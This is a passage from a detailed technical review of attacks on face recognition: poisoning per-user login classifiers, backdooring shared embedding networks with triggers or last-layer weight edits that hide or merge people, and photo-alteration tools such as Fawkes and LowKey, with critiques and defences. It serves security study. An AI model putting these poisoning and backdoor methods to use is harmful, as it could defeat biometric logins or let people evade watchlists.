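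OpenFace was a fairly weak extractor. According to figures cited in the thesis, it reached 92.92% accuracy on a standard test of matching pairs of faces, compared with 99.63% for Google's FaceNet. An extractor that separates people better may make the attack harder, but the thesis doesn't test one.

### The figures of 45% and over 50%

In the summary of his thesis, Garofalo reports that a single added sample reduced accuracy by about 45%. In the conclusion, he connects this figure with the 46 people and the tests of one user against batches of others, so it refers to the one-class SVM, but it doesn't appear in the detailed results. In the weakest setting, accuracy on held-back photos fell by 37 percentage points on average, from 96.7% to 59.9%, and by 55 points in the most vulnerable batch.

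In the paper, Garofalo and colleagues report an authentication error of more than 50% for their most successful attacks on an SVM that classifies FaceNet features. This is the error after the attack, whereas the thesis's 45% is a change in accuracy. The paper's figure probably comes from a one-class SVM, because the most vulnerable batch in the thesis reached an error of 58%, while the two-class SVM never came close to 50%. For judging an ordinary attack in the weakest setting, the average error of about 40% is a better guide than the paper's 50% or the thesis's 45%.

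### Total error and access

The attack maximises the sum of all errors, and the same sum can describe very different outcomes. Suppose that a test uses 50 photos of the user and 50 of each of nine strangers, and that the login gets 50 of the 500 wrong:

| Which photos it gets wrong | Total error | FRR | FAR | Highest IAR of any one stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the user's | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
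| All of one stranger's | 10% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| An equal share of each stranger's | 10% | 0% | 11% | 11% |

In the first case, the attacker has locked the user out but can't get in. The second is a complete success if the attacker is that stranger. The third lets almost anyone in after enough attempts.

Locking out the user can't explain most of the error in the weakest one-class setting. Nobody in the collection had more than 150 photos, and 30 of the user's went into training, so the rest made up at most about 12% of each test set. Rejecting all of them would produce an error of at most about 12%, but the measured error was 41%. The login was also accepting strangers, as the false acceptance rate (FAR) of 43.6% confirms.

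In the two-class tests, an attack could lock a person out while hardly raising the total error. One attack sample caused only two wrong classifications, but if the login also required 85% confidence, the share of the attacked person's photos that failed rose from 8% to 52%.

Even a high FAR doesn't show that a particular attacker gets in. The program could raise the loss by making the classifier accept whichever of the nine strangers were easiest to admit, and Garofalo didn't report each person's acceptance rate. He suspects that the best attacks opened the login to specific people in the batch, and proposes testing one intended attacker at a time in future work.

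The login also worked poorly even before the attack. If at most 12% of the test photos showed the user, the pre-attack error rates imply that it rejected more than a fifth of the user's photos. Uncontrolled celebrity photos are harder to recognize than pictures from a phone's camera, but a phone owner would hardly tolerate that many rejections.

### What the attacker must already have

Garofalo assumes that the attacker knows the training data and the SVM's settings, and can therefore train an exact copy of it. He also assumes that the attacker can insert an image that the system trusts and labels as the user, but he calls this unrealistic and suggests a gradual attack instead, in which every altered image stays above the system's threshold.

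The search in the thesis looks for the sample that does the most damage, whether or not the current classifier would accept it. A login system that trains only on successful matches would discard a rejected sample before it could move the boundary. The measured error rates therefore apply only if the sample gets into the training data, and the chance of that is unknown.

Lovisotto and colleagues criticise the assumption that the attacker knows the template. Their broader objection is that an attacker who can feed in manipulated pictures doesn't need poisoning to log in, and one of the thesis's tests supports this. In that test, the same image search altered a photo of one person until the two-class SVM gave a 94% probability that it showed the other person.

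Two of their other criticisms are less convincing. They group the attack with attacks that interfere with the network's training, but Garofalo poisoned only the user's classifier. They also write that the attack locks the user out, prompting a new enrolment. This may happen, but in the weakest one-class setting the total error after the attack was lower than the FAR, so the login must have refused the user's photos less often than it accepted strangers' photos. The thesis doesn't give the user's refusal rate separately.

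### When a login of this kind is exposed

A per-user classifier can be poisoned if it retrains after enrolment and someone else can add a sample under the user's name. This is hard for an outsider to do when the classifier learns from successful matches, because the sample must first be accepted by the current classifier and pass any liveness check. A system that trains on uploaded photos without checking their source is much easier to attack. Having a person review the photos may not help, since an altered photo can still look like the user.

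A one-class SVM is most vulnerable when ν and the number of training images (n) are both small, as they may be soon after enrolment. Garofalo recommends starting with a higher ν and lowering it as the training set grows, which is sound if νn stays large. In his tests, one attack sample never raised the average error above 4% when νn was 9 or more. But the limit on weight applies to each sample separately, so at a νn of 10, five attack samples could together have half of the weight. A large training set therefore protects much better against a single bad image than against an attacker who can keep adding them.

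A two-class SVM is also trained on samples of other people, which limit how far the boundary can move. This may be why a single attack sample did less damage to it, though the two experiments are too different for a firm comparison.

The attacker must also be able to predict how the classifier will respond. An outsider without an exact copy of the classifier could train a substitute, using a public feature extractor and enough photos of the user. Garofalo expects this to work based on earlier research on other classifiers, but didn't test it on faces.

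## Backdoors in the shared recognition network

The network that computes the embeddings serves every account, often at many customers of the same vendor, so corrupting it can affect people the attacker has never photographed, whereas a poisoned template or per-user classifier affects one account. The attacker might add altered photos to the network's training data, supply the finished network, or edit its weights, the numbers set by training. But the attacker usually doesn't know who will enrol later, which limits what a backdoor can do in a face login.

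### From names to embeddings

A classifier with a fixed list of people has one output for each name, and its training photos are labeled with those names. An attacker can add photos that all contain a trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses, and label them with the chief executive's name. The network learns to associate the glasses with that name and later identifies anyone wearing them as the chief executive.

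An extractor is also trained on photos labeled with names, using a final layer with one output per name. The finished login system doesn't use that layer. The poisoning still affects the embeddings, because the network now gives similar ones to all faces with the trigger. But no user's template is close to those embeddings, so a phone rejects a stranger who wears the trigger, as it rejects other strangers.

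Researchers have found other ways to exploit a corrupted network. An insider can enrol while wearing the trigger, which places a template where the network maps faces wearing it. If the system uses a learned method to compare embeddings, the attacker can corrupt that method. The attacker can also change the embeddings of particular people, so that two people match each other or one person never matches their own template.

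### Early experiments on lists of names

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier of 1,283 people trained on about 600,000 video frames. Their attacker doesn't know the network or the other training images and can only add a few mislabelled images, as a dishonest employee on a data collection team might. (A different group tested printed patches at enrolment in 2024.)

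Five added images were enough to plant a backdoor triggered by a single photo of one person. The images were variations of that photo, labelled with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained network gave the wrong name to the photo and to every new variation of it. This shows that the network had memorised the photo, but the attack may not work on a person at a camera, who never produces the same picture twice.

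Glasses made a more practical trigger. The researchers digitally added the same glasses to photos of different people and labelled them all with the target's name. With 57 such images, the attack succeeded for around 90% of other faces with the glasses, even though the classifier accepted a name only when its probability was above 0.85. Accuracy on ordinary photos stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for the clean network, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

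The attacker's 57 images made up only about one in 10,000 of the training set, but roughly 11% of the images with the target's name, since each name had about 470 images on average. Training also drew the same number of images for every name, regardless of how many images that name had.

Chen and colleagues then photographed five volunteers wearing real sunglasses and reading glasses, from five angles with each pair. They tested each volunteer on a network whose added images included photos of the other four. With sunglasses, two volunteers succeeded every time after 40 added images, but the other three stayed below 100% even with 200. With reading glasses, every volunteer succeeded with at least one of their five photos (20%) after 80 added images.

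They tried three defences against these attacks:

- **Counting the images for each name** didn't expose the target, because the numbers already varied widely.
- **Discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average** removed none of the poisoned ones.
- **Starting from a clean pretrained network** and training only its last layer on the poisoned data made some attacks harder. The glasses then needed 230 added images to pass 90%, but five images were still enough when the trigger was a single photo.

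The clean network gave so little protection because the last layer assigns the names. A login that compares embeddings from a clean extractor has no such layer to poison.

Having people check the labels would catch mislabelled photos. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed an attack that keeps the labels correct. Write f(x) for the features a network computes from an image x, t for the picture that the attacker wants the network to misclassify, and b for an ordinary picture from the class where it should end up. The attacker looks for the x that minimises

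‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term brings x's features close to t's. The second keeps x looking like b, so a checker gives it b's label, and β sets the balance between the two terms. When the classifier learns to put x in b's class, its boundary may move far enough to include t in that class. The attacker doesn't alter t, so this attack has no trigger.

Shafahi and colleagues name face recognition as a possible use and suggest that an attacker could leave a poisoned photo on the web for a data collector to find. But they tested the attack on pictures of dogs and fish and on small images of things like frogs and aeroplanes. When only the last layer was trained, one poisoned image succeeded in all 1,099 dog and fish tests, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. They attribute the perfect score to the layer having more adjustable weights (2,048) than training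 images (1,801), which let it fit every image. When the whole network was trained, attacks with about 50 poisoned images succeeded at most 60% of the time, because the earlier layers also adapted and separated the poisoned images from the target.

Training a shared extractor resembles the harder case, while training a classifier for one user on a fixed extractor resembles the easier one. Each test also involved only one specific picture, so whether an attacker could control how a system identifies a chosen person has not been tested for faces.

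Wenger and colleagues studied backdoors in the physical world in 2021. Le Roux and colleagues group that study with earlier work that used fixed lists of names or examined one network in isolation, so the study is weak evidence about a login that compares embeddings.

### A face that matches everyone

Guo, Tondi and Barni attacked the comparison step in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021). The system they attacked computes embeddings of two photos with the same extractor and passes both to further layers trained to determine whether the photos show the same person. The attacker leaves the extractor unchanged but controls the training of these decision layers, and poisons it so that they output a match whenever one of the photos shows a particular person, the owner of the "master face".

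The researchers tested the system on people who weren't in the training data, using two public collections, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and YouTube Faces. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for a success rate above 90%. This is a second-hand summary of the experiments.

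According to the same survey, the backdoored system was 94% accurate on ordinary photos. That is weak by current standards, since three of the clean extractors that Le Roux and colleagues tested scored between 98.9% and 99.8% on LFW.

In a one-to-one check, the owner of the master face can pass as anyone. They could unlock every phone that uses the corrupted comparison, usually within a few attempts. At a company door that reads a card and then checks the face, they could use the card of whichever employee has the widest access. Earlier backdoors worked for only one chosen victim, and the attacker had to retrain the network for each new one.

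A master face is conspicuous in a gallery search because it matches almost everyone. If it matches 90% of people, a search of 10,000 returns about 9,000 names. A door that opens on any match would still open, but a police reviewer would notice the problem. It would be less obvious in a system that lists only eight candidates, and the attacker's own record might not be among them. The master face might therefore help someone avoid identification, although the experiments measured only impersonation. If its owner is in the gallery, most searches for other people will also return the owner's record.

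The attack depends on learned decision layers that receive both embeddings. According to Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), most leading systems of this kind instead use a simple distance and a fixed threshold. These systems compute each embedding without information about the other face, and a single embedding can't easily be close to those of many people at once.

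To see why, suppose again that all embeddings have a length of one and that those of unrelated people are at right angles. The point that comes equally close to n people is then √(2 − 2/√n) from each of them:

| Number of people to match (n) | Smallest possible distance to all of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 1.34 |

At the threshold of 0.923 that Lovisotto and colleagues used for ResNet-50, one embedding could match at most three unrelated people. To match everyone, the network would have to arrange all the other embeddings around the master face while keeping them apart from one another. This is geometrically possible, but Le Roux and colleagues couldn't train a network to do it. They tried assigning random names to training photos that contained a trigger. They also tried changing the training objective to pull triggered and ordinary embeddings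 together. Neither method succeeded more than 15.2% of the time, and the highest rates came from the networks that had trained least well. Their trigger was an added pattern rather than one person's natural face, so their experiments didn't exactly reproduce the master key attack.

Guo and colleagues didn't test a defence. Replacing the learned comparison with a fixed distance function removes the layers that contain this backdoor, but doesn't protect against a corrupted extractor.

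### An insider who enrols with the trigger

A corrupted extractor is more useful to an attacker who has an accomplice. The accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who wears it later matches the accomplice's template. Le Roux and colleagues found that poisoned data alone was enough for this attack. They report that the only earlier attack of this kind on modern extractors, by Voth and colleagues in 2025, also required control over the training procedure.

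The attack added a trigger to 5% of the training photos and labelled them all with one name. It worked on all five extractor designs, and up to 100% of pairs of different people matched when both wore the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary faces hardly changed. The attack was much less reliable when it added the trigger only to photos that already had the chosen name, so that every label stayed correct.

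The researchers then reduced the share of poisoned photos for one extractor. The attack still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on every test collection when one photo in 2,000 was poisoned, but at most 4.2% of the time when one in 10,000 was. The network trained on batches of 1,024 photos, so at the lower share only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned photo. The researchers think the network forgot the trigger between those batches.

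The researchers therefore recommend large training sets with many people and a limit on the number of photos per person. In a set of 5 million photos, a limit of 500 per person would keep the poisoned photos under any one name to at most one in 10,000 of the total. An attacker might try to get around the limit by spreading the trigger over several names, but the researchers don't report testing this.

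They also tested a defence that works during training. An extractor trained from scratch usually learns the poisoned name faster than the real people, because a simple pattern is easier to recognise than a face. The defence removes the fastest-learned name after every 500 batches, until it has removed ten. It stopped the backdoor in all five designs, but it also removed a few genuine people out of thousands. The algorithm as printed selects the name with the lowest accuracy, which contradicts the text and is probably a mistake. The defence requires control of the training, so it cannot help a customer who buys a finished extractor.

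Such a customer could run a second extractor alongside the first and check that the two agree. Le Roux and colleagues expect this to work against the insider attack but didn't test it. At least one of the extractors has to be clean, and running both takes more computation.

This attack is poorly suited to unlocking someone else's phone, because the owner has no reason to enrol with the attacker's trigger. It suits a workplace where an insider can enrol without supervision. In a police face search, wearing the trigger might also move a person's embedding away from their own record, but Le Roux and colleagues didn't study evasion.

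### What gets through the whole system

A trigger that works when the extractor is tested alone may never reach it in a full system, because the detector must first find the face and the liveness check must accept it. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 complete systems from two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors, and tested 15 attack scenarios, corrupting only one network at a time.

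Two backdoors targeted the face detector. One made it report a face where there was only a printed pattern. The other made it misplace the facial landmarks, so the alignment step produced a distorted face. Tested alone, these attacks succeeded up to 99.3% and 99.6% of the time. Backdoored liveness checks accepted up to 100% of fake faces that carried the trigger.

For a complete system, the researchers multiplied the share of triggered faces that the detector found, the share of those that the liveness check accepted, and the share of the remaining pairs of different people that matched. They call the result the survival rate. These are some of the results for one of the 20 systems:

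| Corrupted network | Trigger | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaced landmarks | Wave pattern over the face | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, misplaced landmarks | Small patch | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector, false face | Wave pattern | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Liveness check | Wave pattern over the face | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
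| Liveness check | Small patch | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Extractor | Wave pattern over the face | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Extractor | Small patch | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| None | Printed mask designed for enrolment attacks | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The liveness check was the main obstacle for small patches. It rejected about four in five live faces with the patch used to attack the extractor, although it was not designed to detect backdoors. Patterns that covered the whole face passed the check far more often, but a guard would notice them more easily.

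The last row is the enrolment attack from 2024, which requires no corrupted network. It did slightly better than the small patch on a backdoored extractor, so an attacker with an insider may gain little from also poisoning the extractor. The rows for the liveness check also suggest this. The extractor in those systems was clean, yet it matched 89.6% of pairs of different people behind the same wave pattern, so much of the effect evidently comes from hiding two faces behind one pattern.

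The survival rate includes the detector and the liveness check only once, but the insider also has to pass them at enrolment. If the two people's results were independent and each had one attempt, the small patch on the extractor would succeed about 4% of the time instead of 19.8%. Counting these checks once is reasonable if the insider can keep trying until enrolment succeeds.

The researchers also tried adding an image-quality check before the liveness check. On the extractor, the wave pattern's survival rate fell from 71.3% to 29.8%, but the small patch's rose from 19.8% to 51.3%. An extra filter can't cause such a rise by itself, so the two tests must have differed in some other way, and the results are little help in judging whether quality checks work.

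All of these results come from digitally altered images. In tests with a camera, a printed pattern that was detected as a face gave a survival rate above 95%. Misplacing landmarks was less reliable because the detector switched between the right and wrong positions. The researchers also trained an extractor to respond to an ordinary sticky note and photographed ten people holding one. About 70% of the attacks succeeded when both photos came from the same day, but only about 20% when they came from different days. The lower figure is the better guide because an attacker would normally arrive some time after the insider enrolled, though it comes from only ten people and one system.

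The liveness checks in the study classified single images as live or fake. Le Roux and colleagues call this a main limitation, because they had little access to the more advanced methods in commercial products. To protect the liveness networks, they recommend backdoor defences developed for ordinary classifiers, but they didn't test them in this study.

*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* describes an attack on liveness checks that uses poisoned training images made with a technique for anonymising faces. These images caused the check to miss specific kinds of fake. The attack doesn't need an insider at enrolment.

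### Hiding or merging people by editing the weights

Zehavi and colleagues showed that an attacker who has the trained network can install a backdoor without training it further. The attacker edits only the last layer, using some photos of the targeted people, and doesn't need to know the acceptance threshold or who else will be in the gallery. An attacker could download a public network, edit it and republish it as an improved version.

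To hide a person, they find the average direction v of that person's embeddings, scaled to a length of one, and remove it from everything the network produces. An embedding e becomes

e − (v · e)v

Suppose embeddings have three numbers and two photos of the person give (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995), which are 0.2 apart. Removing the shared direction leaves (0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0). Scaling these back to a length of one gives (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), which are 2.0 apart. The edit removes what the two photos had in common and magnifies their difference. With 512 numbers, the remainders are usually nearly at right angles to each other, which is still too far apart to match. Other people's embeddings contain very little of the removed direction, so they barely change.

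The attacker merges two people by removing the direction in which the average vectors of their photos differ. If the averages are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both become (0.5, 0.5, 0). This also spreads out each person's photos, so a second adjustment pulls them closer together.

They tested both edits on FaceNet, whose accuracy on LFW was 99.35% before the attack:

| Edit | Wrong decisions on the targeted people | Accuracy on other people |
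|---|---|---|
| Hide one of ten celebrities | 97.0% to 98.3% | 99.25% to 99.38% |
| Hide all ten | 96.4% to 97.8% | 98.87% |
| Merge one of four pairs | 98.1% to 98.5% | 99.23% to 99.33% |
| Merge all four pairs | 97.9% to 99.1% | 98.98% |

The pairs included Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, so the two people in a pair don't have to look alike. A single edit would be very hard to notice in an accuracy test. Hiding all ten people raised the error rate on everyone else from 0.65% to 1.13%, which a careful buyer might notice by comparing the network with the original.

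A stricter threshold makes hiding easier and merging harder. On a test collection of lookalikes, where the threshold was stricter, hiding succeeded in over 99% of comparisons and merging in 77%. With a network trained on other photos, merging fell to 68%. Phones and passport gates should have much stricter thresholds than these tests, so the rates of about 98% probably overstate how often merging would work there.

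At a passport gate, merging lets an accomplice travel on the other person's passport. Hiding someone only makes the gate refuse them, but it lets them evade a watchlist search and stops the operator from linking sightings of them by different cameras. Neither attack requires the person to wear anything unusual.

Defences that look for triggers don't work here, because there is no trigger. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), for example, proposes TrueBiometric, a defence for one-to-many systems that detects triggers with vision-language models and neutralises them with noise. It would find no trigger in an unaltered face. The paper also describes one-to-one systems as needing training data for only one person, which is true of enrolment but not of the shared extractor.

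Zehavi and colleagues propose checking the last layer's weights instead. Removing a direction leaves the layer with one fewer independent direction than it has outputs, which almost never happens in ordinary training. But they also describe a modified edit that passes this check by restoring the missing direction but not the lost information.

An operator could also test the network on the people on a watchlist. Comparing two photos of each person should reveal anyone the network never matches, and comparing different people on the list should reveal any two the network treats as the same person. Zehavi and colleagues didn't test this. The check would miss an accomplice whose photo the operator doesn't have.

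### What exposes a system

A system is exposed if its operator can't trace where its networks and their training data came from. This applies to the detector and the liveness check as well as the extractor. Good results on a public accuracy test don't rule out a backdoor, since most of the successful ones barely changed those results. Getting a network from its original developer and verifying that nobody has altered it protects against later edits, but not against poisoned training data.

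For a phone, the most serious possibilities are a learned comparison that accepts a master face and a liveness check that accepts a photo of the owner. A backdoor could also make the network treat the attacker and the owner as the same person, but the attacker would have to choose the victim before supplying the network. For an office door, the attack depends on unsupervised enrolment, because the insider has to enrol with the trigger in view. Someone who watches the enrolment and asks people to remove unusual objects can prevent this without knowing anything about the network.

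A police or border search is most vulnerable to edits to the network that hide a person. The operator may never notice a missed match, and a stricter threshold makes missed matches more likely. An operator who keeps several photos of each wanted person can at least check that each person's photos still match one another whenever the vendor updates the network.

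## Altering photos before a face search engine collects them

Someone who wants to stay out of face search results can alter the photos they post online, some of which may end up in a search company's gallery, and doesn't have to corrupt a network. Companies such as Clearview AI and PimEyes copy billions of photos from the web, compute an embedding for each and let customers search them with a picture of a face. If the stored embeddings are far from those of the person's unaltered photos, a search using a later photo from a street camera should return somebody else or nobody. This is poisoning rather than evasion because the altered photos are in the gallery and the camera photo is ordinary. The poisoner is usually the person being searched for, and the researchers who build these tools regard the search company as the intruder.

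### How Fawkes and LowKey alter a photo

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, introduced the best-known tool of this kind, which people had downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021. Fawkes first picks another person whose embeddings are very different from the user's. Write f(x) for the embedding of the user's photo x, and t for a photo of the other person. Fawkes looks for the altered photo x′ that minimises

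‖f(x′) − f(t)‖, while the visible difference between x and x′ stays below a set limit

Fawkes uses nearly the same calculation as the clean-label attack by Shafahi and colleagues, but that attack gets one chosen picture misclassified, while Fawkes is meant to make the system fail on every later photo of the user.

When the user and the operator had the same extractor, the operator's system recognised the user in none of the later photos. Protection dropped when the extractors differed, but returned to at least 95% when Fawkes prepared the photos on extractors trained to resist small changes. Shan and colleagues also uploaded 50 altered photos of one co-author to Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++, then tested each service with 32 unaltered photos. None of the services recognised the co-author in any of the 32 when Fawkes had used the resistant extractors. When it had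 used ordinary extractors, protection was 100% on Azure, 34% on Amazon and zero on Face++.

Most of these tests used a classifier with a fixed list of names, where the user is safe whenever another name fits better. Protection rose from 68% with two names on the list to above 99% with more than six.

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that large search systems don't train a classifier on each person's photos, and that a gallery of 50 images is too small a test. Their own tool has no target person. In simplified form, it looks for the x′ that maximises

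(average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² and ‖f(x) − f(blurred x′)‖²) − α × (visible difference between x and x′)

where α sets how much visible change the tool tolerates. The calculation averages the distances over four networks, so that the result depends less on any one of them. It also includes face detection and alignment, as in a real system. The blurred copy is there because an operator might smooth the photos to remove the alteration.

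For the Amazon test, the researchers used photos of 530 celebrities and a million photos of other people. They altered every gallery photo of 100 celebrities and searched with unaltered ones. The Azure test had only the 530 celebrities. The table shows how often the right person appeared in the results:

| Gallery photos | Amazon, first result | Amazon, first 50 results | Azure, first result |
|---|---|---|---|
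| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Cherepanova and colleagues were testing a rival's tool, Fawkes, but they used its published code at the strongest setting. Their result is more informative than the perfect score from one co-author's photos, especially about police searches that return a list of candidates.

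### The photo is fixed and the model is replaceable

Both tools have to work against whatever the operator does later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that they can't do this in practice. Once the operator has copied a photo, its owner can't change the alteration, but the operator can keep the photo for years and try new models on it. The owner also never learns whether the alteration worked, because the operator's system is private.

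In evasion, by contrast, the person acts after the operator has chosen a model. Someone who wears printed glasses in front of a camera can try other glasses if the operator changes the model.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two kinds of operator on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people in turn, they altered all of that person's gallery photos, then searched with unaltered photos and took the nearest stored photo as the answer. Against an ordinary extractor, the tools worked fairly well, with error rates of 55% to 77% for protected people, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

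The first operator adapts by running the public tools on photos of other people and training the extractor to produce similar embeddings for the altered and unaltered versions. After training on 265 of the celebrities, the extractor made no more errors on protected people than on the average person. The researchers also trained a detector that recognised altered photos with 99.8% accuracy for both LowKey and the strongest setting of Fawkes. A detector trained only on Fawkes was 99.4% accurate on LowKey, but one trained only on LowKey missed more than half of the photos altered with Fawkes.

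The second operator knows nothing about the tools and switches to better extractors as they appear. The original Fawkes had little effect on any extractor except the one it was designed against. An update in April 2021 raised the error to 100% on a newer extractor and worked on several older ones, but it failed against MagFace, a recogniser published the month before. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against CLIP, an OpenAI model for images and text that the researchers had retrained on faces. CLIP's error under LowKey was 16%, about twice its error on unaltered photos.

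These face experiments support the waiting strategy less directly than the paper suggests. The Fawkes update failed against MagFace, which is older than the update, and LowKey held up against MagFace even though MagFace appeared two months after it. OpenAI released CLIP in the same month as LowKey, although the retraining method came later. The failures mainly show that an alteration may not work against a model design it wasn't made for, regardless of the model's age.

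A separate test with pictures of ordinary objects gives better evidence of how the effect of altering pictures changes over time. The researchers altered the pictures to mislead four networks available in 2015, and none of the four then had the right answer in its top five guesses for any picture. A network from December 2015 had it for 36% of the altered pictures and one from October 2020 for 86%, compared with 97% on unaltered pictures. Progress was uneven, as another network from 2020 reached only 70%.

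A better tool can't protect old photos. The Fawkes update had completely defeated one extractor, but that extractor's error was only 6% when half of a person's photos carried the update and half carried the original alteration. An operator can also ignore new photos and search only those posted before the first tools came out. This works for as long as the face stays recognisable, a period that Grother's figures indicate is shorter for people photographed in their early teens.

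Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation rather than better tools. They also warn that people who trust a tool may post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

### What the Fawkes researchers replied

Clearview AI's chief executive raised some of these objections in 2020, saying that Fawkes came too late and that his company could train on altered photos. In UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Ben Zhao of the Fawkes team replies that such training would corrupt the model, because the company wouldn't know which photos people had altered. The adaptive operator avoids this problem by altering the training photos itself.

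Zhao also argues that a person's altered photos will eventually outnumber the old ones, and his colleague Shawn Shan says that Fawkes remains successful when they do. But in one test in their own paper, protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of a person's photos were unaltered. Their remedy is a second account under another name, with photos altered so that their embeddings resemble the user's real ones. This kept protection above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's photos were unaltered, but the user had to know which extractor the operator had. When the user prepared for four possible extractors at once, protection was 65%.

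There is little disagreement that Fawkes may not keep working over time. Shan and colleagues write that they are "under no illusion" that it is future-proof and call it a first step. They also did not intend it to withstand an operator looking for one particular person. *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey from the same laboratory, describes this as a general limit of such tools, which are designed against systems that collect everybody's photos.

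### A person with 100 photos online

Suppose a person has 100 photos online and has altered 70 of them. The operator stores all 100 embeddings separately and searches with a new camera image of that person. The altered photos are at a distance of about 1.20 from the new image, the nearest stranger in the gallery is at 0.75, and the 30 unaltered photos range from 0.45 to 0.95. The search returns the photo at 0.45, which carries the person's name, so the 70 altered photos have no effect on the result.

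The camera image may be poor, so that most of the unaltered photos lose to some stranger. Assume that each of them has a 10% chance of being nearer than every stranger's photo, that these chances are independent and that altered photos never win. The chance that at least one of the 30 wins is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. For other numbers of unaltered photos, and for a better camera image, the chances are:

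| Unaltered photos | Person found, poor image (10% per photo) | Person found, better image (50% per photo) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 30 | 96% | Over 99.99% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Altering 70 photos therefore achieves almost nothing, and most of the protection comes from altering the last few. Photos from the same occasion tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chances would be somewhat lower than in the table. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also found in experiments that one unaltered photo among otherwise altered ones was enough to weaken the protection significantly. Friends, employers and newspapers post photos too.

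Altered photos can hide a person if the operator instead stores only an average for each person. If all the altered photos lie 1.20 from the unaltered ones in the same direction, the average moves by 70% of that, or 0.84. With an acceptance threshold of 0.80, a typical unaltered photo of the person no longer matches. Hiding in a gallery is harder under the nearest-sample rule because one unaltered photo is enough to find the person, although the same rule makes a login easy to poison.

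### Tools and tests from 2025 and 2026

The tables above assume that the search image is unaltered, but an investigator might instead search with an altered photo copied from someone's profile. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Protego* that older tools fail badly in this case because they push all of a person's photos into the same region, where the altered photos match one another.

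Protego learns one pattern per user, fits it to the pose in each photo and adds it in about a tenth of a second on a fast graphics card. It trains the pattern to make a user's altered photos differ from one another as well as from the unaltered ones. On one collection, recall (the share of a person's K stored photos that appear among the first K results) was 71.7% without protection. It fell to about 1% when only the stored photos or only the search photos carried the pattern, and to 18.1% when both did. When the pattern wasn't trained to make altered photos differ from one another, recall was 78.5%, so the altered photos were easier to find than unaltered ones.

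A recall of 18% still leaves the person exposed, because an investigator may need only one photo. Someone with 92 stored photos, like one of the celebrities in the test, would have about 17 of them in the first 92 results. Protego also reduced recall on two recognisers that were not used to prepare it, from 98% to 34% on MagFace and from 82% to 20% on FaceNet.

Blurring and compressing the photos didn't defeat Protego. Wang and colleagues dismiss retraining as impractical because somebody would have to label the altered photos by hand. This argument is unconvincing because Protego's code is public, and an operator could make labelled pairs the same way Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did.

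The protection rates in many papers are also unreliable. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined how researchers had tested 13 methods published since 2021. Most of the tests gave the network the whole photo or a rough crop, whereas a deployed system aligns the face first. Alignment enlarges the face and samples the pixels at different positions, which can destroy a fine pattern. The next table shows how often an altered photo no longer matched its original, averaged over four networks. None of the four had a part in preparing the alterations used to test it:

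| Method | Whole photo | Aligned face | Aligned face, with alignment included in the preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, a standard way of altering images | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| The researchers' earlier method, which favours the face | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |

On three more modern recognisers, alignment removed 90% to 98% of the first method's protection and 20% to 69% of the second's. Including alignment in the preparation raised protection by 24 to 58 percentage points on these recognisers and a commercial system. LowKey included alignment from the start, but Parlayıcı and colleagues say later work dropped it.

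They also criticise the thresholds, which researchers have copied from paper to paper since 2021. These should give a FAR of 1% but gave 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photos. Even a FAR of 1% would return 10,000 strangers from a gallery of a million. A large search therefore needs a stricter threshold, which makes hiding easier. If the operator instead looks at the nearest few candidates, a rate measured against a threshold is a poor guide to whether the person is among them.

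A person who has altered every photo with a well-prepared method can therefore realistically expect some protection against existing recognisers. Tests cannot establish whether this protection will last, because they can only use recognisers that already exist.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. It studies painted face patterns used for evasion rather than poisoning, but these also have to work on unknown recognisers. The patterns were very effective against convolutional networks, the older design, but had mixed results against vision transformers, the type of network in the CLIP model that resisted LowKey.

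### How visible the alterations are

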